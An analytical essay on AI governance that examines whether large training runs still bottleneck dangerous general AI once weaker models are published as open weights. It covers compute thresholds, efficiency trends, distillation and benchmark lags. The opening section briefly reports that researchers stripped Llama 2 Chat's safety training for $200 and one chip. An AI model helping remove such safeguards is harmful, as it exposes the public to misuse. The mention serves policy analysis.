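# Does frontier-scale compute still limit who can build dangerous general AI when weaker models are open?

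## The claim that large training runs remain the bottleneck

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts those numbers using a large amount of data until the model performs its tasks well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the finished weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. Publication is hard to undo because people keep the copies they have saved, and a published model's safeguards can be removed cheaply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip.

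Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $70 million at the rental prices they assume. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first large run on text. Post-training, which follows and includes reinforcement learning, uses far less. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer's R&D compute is larger than its training compute because it also includes experiments and synthetic data.

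Compute governance is policy that monitors or limits AI through chips, data centres and training runs. Sastry and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and very few firms can make the advanced ones, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. The usual instrument is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such a threshold "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

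### A tiered policy and the leak in it

Some proposals would regulate models by tier. One of the more detailed is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It grades models on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model weak in all three would face no requirements. A model strong in one could be trained without permission, one strong in all three would need approval before training, and any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP would be prohibited. The proposal rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as intelligent but narrow, and GPT-4 as general.

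Aguirre's tiers cover all training and deployment, with no exemption for open weights. Applying the same tiers only to release would give the policy discussed here, in which anyone may publish the weights of narrow or weak models, while strong general models stay closed.

Critics object that the open tier would also release general capability. Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote, writing that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. Another footnote describes how a developer with a fixed compute budget might build a specialist model by spending half on general pre-training and half on a narrow range of skills. The model would be superhuman in its field and have near-human general intelligence. Publishing it as a narrow model would release that general intelligence too, and other people could then train the model to be broader again or use its outputs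 to train a different one.

### The reply in four premises

The reply is that this leakage matters little. A leaked model is still well short of a dangerous one, and closing the distance takes compute on a scale that governments can watch. For that to work, four things have to be true:

1. Dangerous general capability needs a large training run.
2. Open models do not cut that need below what governments can watch.
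3. Governments can see such runs and stop them.
4. Whatever delay remains before others catch up is long enough to be useful.

This argument is a reconstruction. Each premise has its own defenders, but none of the writers discussed here sets out the whole argument. Those who come closest were writing about thresholds or treaties, and they treated open tiers as a side issue, if at all.

Aguirre is the most emphatic about the need for scale, writing that there is at present "only one way to make powerful and general AI", which is massive computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, bases its draft treaty on the same belief. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that more general and more hazardous models "take correspondingly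 larger training runs to create", at least as of mid-2025.

Heim and Koessler are more guarded. In their account, compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. They therefore treat compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk and a threshold as only an initial filter, to be followed by closer tests. The reply requires a considerably stronger claim, because a filter can miss a few dangerous models if other checks catch them, but large training runs are not a bottleneck if some dangerous models can be built without them.

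Sastry and colleagues also name an exception relevant to a tiered policy. AlphaFold 2 reached superhuman performance at its task with under 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A specialist model trained with that much compute could be harmful in some fields. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The premise about scale therefore applies only to general capability. A government that opened narrow models could not rely on compute to identify the dangerous ones and would need a separate rule for them.

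Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the reliance on scale more broadly. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, she calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and thinks fixed thresholds will probably fail. Heim and Koessler answer that she misjudges what thresholds are for. Their answer seems fair as a defence of filters, but it does not resolve her doubt about the bottleneck.

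Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, challenges the claim by pointing to inference compute, the compute used each time a model runs. Developers can raise performance by spending more of it, letting the model reason for longer or try many answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, or roughly a fivefold increase. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Many techniques stop helping well before that point, as Ord says, though developers keep finding ways to scale them further.

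Ord expects open models to matter less for the spread of dangerous capabilities if progress depends on using more inference, because whoever downloads a model has to pay for that inference. This is less reassuring when an attacker needs only a few answers, since they may be able to afford far more inference on each one. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an emerging position in this literature that training thresholds remain useful for pre-screening but are not enough for a regulatory regime on their own.

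The premise about open models has the fewest defenders. The closest to a defence is *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot keep up by innovating, copying or distilling. Distillation might reduce the compute they need several-fold, though the evidence is patchy, but probably not tenfold. However, the essay is about competition for first place, and a developer can be dangerous without coming first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues instead that distillation and model reuse let developers reach comparable capability with substantially less compute, possibly below the thresholds.

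The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. They reason that many of these models are already public and nobody can stop people from using them, but that preventing large modifications is still feasible. The lower limit makes sense only if starting from existing weights saves a great deal of compute.

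Sastry and colleagues, Aguirre, and Scher and colleagues agree that governments can detect and stop large training runs, because the chips are expensive and only a handful of firms make them. They worry about how long this will last. Sastry and colleagues note that developers may learn to split one run across many smaller data centres. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would leave governments with many runs to supervise.

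People judge the delay between closed and open models by what they want it for. Here the frontier means the most capable models at a given date, counting only released ones unless stated otherwise, and a trailing developer is one whose best model falls short of it. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open one matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months since January 2026. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the compute that governments can control to protect society from the compute they cannot, which requires a period when responsible developers have the better models. Aguirre thinks a package of caps, liability and licensing would provide "both valuable time and crucial control", even as cheaper chips make the caps harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues want a far longer delay, and warn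 that even five years might be too short to learn how to make very capable systems safe. A few months may be enough for software companies to patch their products, but it is of little use for that kind of research.

### Three meanings of "binding"

An input is the binding constraint when a shortage of it sets the limit, so that more of the other inputs would help little. People who call compute the binding constraint on AI can mean three different things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

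People who make this claim may mean that compute limits who can advance the frontier, as Epoch AI argues. If a new technique helps rich and poor developers equally, a developer with ten times as much compute as another keeps that tenfold advantage.

The claim may mean that compute limits who can reach a given level of danger after others have reached it. That limit loosens every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and for this reason they want to restrict research as well as training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of this progress. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer get more from the same budget. Large investors therefore reach a new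 capability first, and by the time smaller ones reach it, the leaders have moved well beyond it.

Sastry and colleagues accept both trends and say the damage to compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. Defenders with a lasting lead have some protection if an attacker must beat their models to do harm. But if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, better models elsewhere may not help much.

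They may instead mean that compute limits a developer who starts from open weights. In that case only the additional compute counts, because someone else has already paid for the original training. The reply to the leakage objection depends on this second meaning, but most of the evidence for that reply concerns training at the frontier.

An example shows how much the three can differ. The useful measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a developer uses it. Suppose that general capability becomes dangerous at the level that 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training produces today, and that governments monitor every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that someone has published a general model pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and that post-training can improve it as much as ten times more pre-training would, using 1% of the original compute. These assumptions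 are in line with Heim and Koessler, who report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute and that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as up to 5 to 20 times more pre-training compute would. The times below extend an estimate by Scher and colleagues that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days.

| Developer's aim | New training compute (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s | Above the watched level? |
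|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-train ten times beyond the dangerous level | 10²⁷ | 2,000 years | Yes |
| Reach the dangerous level from scratch today | 10²⁶ | 200 years | Yes |
| Reach it from scratch in three years, with needs falling threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 years | No |
| Reach it today from the open weights | 10²³ | 73 days | No |

On the same date, compute limits the developer in the first row, who needs an enormous cluster, but hardly limits the one in the last row, who needs sixteen chips and ten weeks.

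The example favors the trailing developer. Enhancements can produce a tenfold gain, but not all of them will. Companies also usually post-train a model before publishing it, which leaves less for the next person to add. Changing how the law counts compute would help only partly. Heim and Koessler advise regulators to count only pre-training compute, which would exclude the ten-week project. Aguirre would add the compute a model inherits from its parent or teacher, which would put the project over the legal threshold, but its sixteen chips would be no easier to find.

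The result depends most on the assumption that the open model is only a factor of ten below the dangerous level. If the best open model had taken 10²³ FLOP to train, the same gain would leave it a hundred times short. A regime that allowed only narrow models to be opened could in principle keep that gap wide. AlphaFold 2 offers little head start towards a general system because it is small and specialised in proteins, but a specialist built on a large general model, as in Aguirre's sketch, offers nearly as much of a head start as the general model itself.

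Such a regime would also begin with general models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Closing the general tier now would prevent new releases from improving that stock, but trailing developers would keep the head start that the existing models give them.

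## What simple models of compute and efficiency predict

A trailing developer can close a gap by using more chips, by using them better, or by starting from something that a stronger developer has already built. One formula combines these:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency × borrowed saving

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much better training methods and better data have reduced the compute needed since some starting date. A value of 3 means that one operation now achieves what took three at that date. The borrowed saving is the factor by which using other people's models reduces the compute a developer needs. It is 1 for a developer who borrows nothing, and 5 if training on a stronger model's outputs cuts the compute needed to a fifth.

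The usual definition of effective compute leaves out the compute that developers save by borrowing from existing models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho warns that distillation fits that definition poorly, because it reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability without raising the highest level that the same compute can reach. Borrowing therefore helps developers catch up, but it saves less compute as they approach the best model available to borrow from. Open weights are less limited in this way because developers can train them further, though each step past the original takes additional compute.

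### Access and performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown model performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the money invested, f_h gives the compute that money buys, and f_a gives the performance that compute yields, which depends on algorithmic efficiency. Both functions rise over time, so the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same spending buys better performance (the performance effect). The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

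In this model, smaller developers eventually reach a dangerous capability no matter how far ahead the leaders are by then, and the cost of compute only determines when. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect oversight of large investors to address the worst risks "at least for a time".

The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that all developers are equally efficient, and that they use only models they have trained themselves. But leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret than before, which widens the gap further. Published weights narrow the gap, and the borrowed saving includes this effect in the calculation.

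### How soon an old level gets cheap

Suppose a developer first reaches some level of capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, and efficiency then triples every year. After t years, reaching that level takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP, which falls to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years. A developer with a borrowed fivefold saving in compute can stay within the threshold once efficiency has doubled, which takes about 0.6 years. In general, the wait in years is log(10 ÷ saving) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain).

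The price of reaching a given level of capability falls faster than the number of operations required, because chips also improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. With efficiency also tripling each year, the price falls about 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run without bringing it below a compute threshold.

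The tripling comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho, its first author, now gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho also concedes that the paper assumed all companies had equally good methods and data at any given time, which is clearly false. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a threefold figure, but for the efficiency of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such similar numbers reflect quite different accounts of progress and do not confirm one another.

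More recent estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, modelled as k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a common recipe, and then measured how fast b rose among frontier models. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year, but the results ranged from no fall to fiftyfold. Anson Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

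These studies mostly try to measure progress at the frontier, but the wait in this example depends on catch-up, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, measured catch-up in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold on a weighted average. The rates for individual lines ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and a commenter took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter added that developers are more likely to have trained newer models towards the benchmarks. Scher's all-things-considered estimate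 is twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

As one check, Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer model beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. However, it reasons at length before answering, so some of the compute has moved from training to use.

The lowest estimate, a gain of 1.57 times a year, comes from small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with public recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

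| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years with a fivefold borrowed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20× | Scher, catch-up only | 0.8 | Already included |

The rate in the top row is probably too slow, because it applies a result from runs ten million times smaller and leaves out post-training. Scher's rate already includes distillation, so adding a separate reduction in compute for distillation would count it twice. The other rates may also include some distillation, since companies often do not disclose it.

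A policy of opening only narrow models would be meant to push the borrowed saving back towards 1. In this example, that could lengthen the wait by up to 1.5 years if efficiency triples each year, or up to 0.7 years if it grows tenfold each year. The delay would be shorter if developers could still train on the outputs of closed general models or start from general models already in circulation. Scher's twentyfold rate would probably be lower under such a policy, since it comes from years in which developers could learn from strong open models. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, so their sixfold estimate should apply better.

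### What a lag of a few months implies

The same arithmetic converts a lag into a gap in effective compute. Suppose frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so frontier effective compute grows twelvefold. The frontier then has 12^(4/12), or about 2.3, times the effective compute of a model four months behind, and about 5.2 times that of a model eight months behind.

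A trailing developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be about 11 months behind if it were equally efficient and borrowed nothing. To be only four months behind, it would have to cut the compute it needs by a factor of about 4.4 (10 ÷ 2.3). To be eight months behind, it would need a factor of about 1.9. Distillation, better methods or better data could each save that much. So a four-month lag, which is about what Epoch AI reports for open models in 2026, is compatible with compute being a real handicap.

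Current growth rates reduce the saving required. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The first row of the table uses the illustrative numbers, and the other rows combine fivefold growth with three of the efficiency rates above.

| Yearly growth of frontier effective compute | Lag from a tenfold compute gap alone | Saving behind a four-month lag | Saving behind an eight-month lag |
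|---|---|---|---|
| 12× (4 × 3) | 11 months | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 15× (5 × 3) | 10 months | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 30× (5 × 6) | 8 months | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 50× (5 × 10) | 7 months | 2.7 | 0.7 |

When the frontier moves faster, each month of lag represents a larger gap, so less is left to attribute to a saving. A saving below 1 means the trailing developer got less out of its compute than the leader did.

The tenfold gap is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI's figure compares Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 with the combined spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. That spending also pays for experiments and serving customers, so it does not give the ratio between two training runs. If the runs differed only threefold, then at fifteenfold growth the trailing developer would be about five months behind even with no saving in compute, and a four-month lag would need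 little explanation. The runs themselves may have differed tenfold in one well-known case. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek came close to o1 on some benchmarks within months.

Growth in frontier compute may also slow. Spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026). But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that these companies have been growing faster than the world's total supply and may capture a much larger share of it within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on chip production, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the compute used in frontier training runs grew at that rate while efficiency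 kept tripling each year, a developer whose compute remained at a tenth of the frontier's would trail by about 14 months instead of 10.

### Gains that depend on scale

Both examples treat efficiency as a single multiplier for runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models of two designs, LSTMs, which were common before 2017, and transformers, which have dominated since. They express a gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C ÷ f(C) operations to match the old method's performance with C operations. If f is constant, the gain is the same at every scale.

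For most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, f was small and roughly constant. All the tested changes together, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was about eightfold at one level of prediction error and 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better split of compute between model size and data, whose benefit also depends on scale, contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. These two changes account for 88% of the estimated total gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small compute budgets, the total gain stays below 100-fold.

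According to one analysis, algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets. Someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP might have seen only a twentyfold gain from better algorithms over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in that time.

Scale dependence is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist seeking dangerous capabilities, but much less of one for a company that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. By the definition of f, the gain depends on the level of capability, whoever is trying to reach it. A company trying to match a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP therefore gets the large gain that applies at that level, provided it can afford the reduced run.

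The same results also suggest that the access effect could stall. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a single method can look like a steady flow of new ones if its advantage over the method it replaced grows with compute. Anyone who keeps comparing it with the old method as budgets grow will see continual progress. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, modern transformers trained with ever more compute appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Their advantage over plain transformers stays at twofold, so by that comparison the yearly improvement is zero. If all recent progress were like this, reaching a capability level first reached by today's transformers would take just as much compute until someone found a new method.

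Scher's data are evidence against that extreme. Transformers first reached the levels in that data set from 2023 onwards, and the compute needed to reach nearly all of those levels still fell several-fold a year or more. Better data may be a large part of the reason. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes between 2019 and 2025, although their combined yearly rate implies an overall gain of about 15-fold, well below the roughly 44-fold product of the two. They used public data sets, which small developers can also download. They suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models more than large ones, whereas the transformer helped large models more.

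The exact numbers are less believable than the direction of the effect. Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while some of the conclusions extend to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training, and their account ends in 2023. They attribute 72% of the gains to the transformer, on a logarithmic scale, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes about 20% to it.

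Scale may also matter for discovering new methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a developer without much compute may never notice a method whose benefits appear only in large training runs. The developer can still copy the method once others show that it works. A limit on the size of training runs might therefore slow algorithmic progress for everyone, which would make compute governance somewhat more effective than the simple formula implies.

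### What would count against the claim

Anyone who chooses the saving after seeing the lag can make the formula fit almost any value, so a fair test has to fix the run sizes and growth rates beforehand.

If compute limits trailing developers, a wider compute gap between their training runs and the frontier's should mean a longer lag. At fifteenfold annual growth, a gap that widened from threefold to tenfold should add about five months. If the lag instead stayed at four months while the gap kept widening and the frontier kept its pace, trailing developers' compute savings would be growing as fast as the gap, and compute would explain little about who keeps up. A developer that took the lead with a tenth of the compute would be even stronger evidence against compute as a limit, at least at the frontier, because distillation cannot explain overtaking.

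For dangerous capabilities, the absolute level matters more than the lag. The claim would be hard to defend if capability levels first reached with 10²⁶ FLOP kept being matched within months, across a broad set of tests, by training runs too small for governments to monitor. If those runs started from scratch, dangerous general capability would soon stop requiring a large training run. If they started from open weights, the premise that open models do not reduce the compute needed below what governments can monitor would be wrong.

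DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 65.9 on the benchmark index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much (80% interval: a two-hundredth to a half). The commenter who had called the method unreliable forecast 3 × 10²³. Even at the rate implied by the commenter's forecast, a capability level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than 10²⁵ within a year.

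Releasing only narrow models openly would be a cleaner test of whether open models are the main source of leakage. Catch-up in general capability should then slow, because developers would have no new general weights to build on. If catch-up continued at the same rate, open models would not have been the main source, but the need for large training runs would still be shrinking.

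## Benchmark measurements of how far open models trail

Estimates of open models' lag in the spring of 2026 range from two months to ten. Much of that spread comes from which tests analysts choose and how they turn scores into dates. The difference matters because a four-month lag implies quite different savings in compute from an eight-month lag.

### From scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To measure how far open models trail, an analyst picks a score and counts the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025, and R1 reached several of the scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach.

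Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets the same 130-day lag for R1 from an index of many benchmarks, but other tests show longer lags. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put R1 12.1 points behind on a set of reasoning benchmarks. They find that open models took 8.5 months to close that gap, with DeepSeek's updated R1 in May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open model had caught up with o1 after 11 months.

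Because capability advances in jumps, estimates of the lag can also differ when everyone accepts the scores. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) scores 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 153.5, and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6. Considering only these three, the lag is more than eight months if measured from the release of GPT-5, the closed model that Kimi K2.6 beat, but only five months if measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to exceed Kimi's score.

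Raschka's rule gives the five-month lag because it counts from the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open model's exact score. Fixed thresholds tend to give longer lags. If the threshold were 150, GPT-5 would have crossed it in August 2025 and the lag would be more than eight months.

Analysts can also date a gap in two ways. A backward-looking lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. A forward-looking lag measures how long open models will take to match a given closed model. The first method dates R1's 4.3-month gap to January 2025, and the second dates it to September 2024.

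The forward-looking lag, the time left before a new capability becomes public, is more useful to a government, but nobody can know it for the newest models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points and the best open model had 337, so the lag for scores above 337 was still unknown. An average lag that leaves out such cases will be too short, which is a good reason to report the backward-looking figure.

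The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate averages the gap over every day, so unlike a release-day figure, it includes this waiting time.

### How an index merges benchmarks

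Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, after which all the best models score close to 100%. An index links old tests to new ones. Ho and colleagues, whose capability score also underlies the sixfold efficiency estimate, use this equation for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that together best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. Analysts can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they did take.

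Only differences between scores on such a scale are meaningful. Epoch AI uses the method in its Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects that he objects to averaging results when presenting his own models, because an average can hide one very different result.

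### One level of capability, several lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap was seven points. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of its time.

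Epoch AI reports that open models trailed by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, which corresponds to a gap of eight points (90% interval: 7 to 11). Epoch AI calls this slightly larger than the earlier gap. The evidence for a change is thin, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the method changed. The first study averaged over levels of capability and the second over days.

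The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled data, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those refits. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. The eight-point gap includes no such allowance. It roughly equals the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

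CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026. CAISI ran nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a simpler version of the equation above, in which success rises equally steeply with capability on every task.

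On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5 and 460 points below GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

Epoch AI and CAISI thus agree fairly closely about how capable the best open models were that spring. Epoch AI's index places Kimi K2.6 slightly above GPT-5, and CAISI rates DeepSeek V4 about equal to GPT-5. Their headline estimates of the lag differ by a factor of two, largely because Epoch AI counts a near-tie as catching up. The choice of model may add a little to the difference, since Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored Kimi K2.6 two points above DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

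### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's own report gives a much shorter lag for the same model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI also found small differences on some well-known public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. When scores are this close to the maximum, a test can't show a large gap between models.

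DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by wide margins on other tests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 46% and 79%. DeepSeek V4 also did much worse on a hacking test.

Contamination is one possible reason for this pattern. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score partly measures memory. A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely imitate a benchmark's questions. Both raise scores on public tests more than they raise general ability, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models do more of this.

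A 2026 analysis estimated how far open models trail closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. About 110 of these intervals passed its checks. The current lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

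Agreement between two separate sets of tests makes the growth more believable, but the difference between public and private tests has other possible causes:

- **Subject matter.** All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where the lag was longest, were private.
- **Degraded hosting.** To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside companies that promise not to retain data. Faulty set-ups at those companies can lower scores slightly, and testers may not notice.
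- **Incomplete secrecy.** OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and closed developers may have seen ARC puzzles when their models were tested. Either would have helped closed models.
- **Lucky results.** The first model to cross a threshold has often had a good run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early.

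All four could make the private-test lag look too long. But the authors also suspect that the lag in everyday work could exceed ten months, because developers train on the kinds of task that make good tests, and large closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

Bad hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it rented itself, used the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score as a check.

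Critics have questioned other parts of CAISI's method. CAISI scores Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% on ARC-AGI-2, where the benchmark's owners report about 69%, and GPT-5.5 at 79%, where they report 85%. CAISI notes that it averages across tasks, while the official method combines them differently. The discrepancy lowers the American models' scores, so it does not by itself create a gap with DeepSeek. However, CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 is not comparable with official scores for other models.

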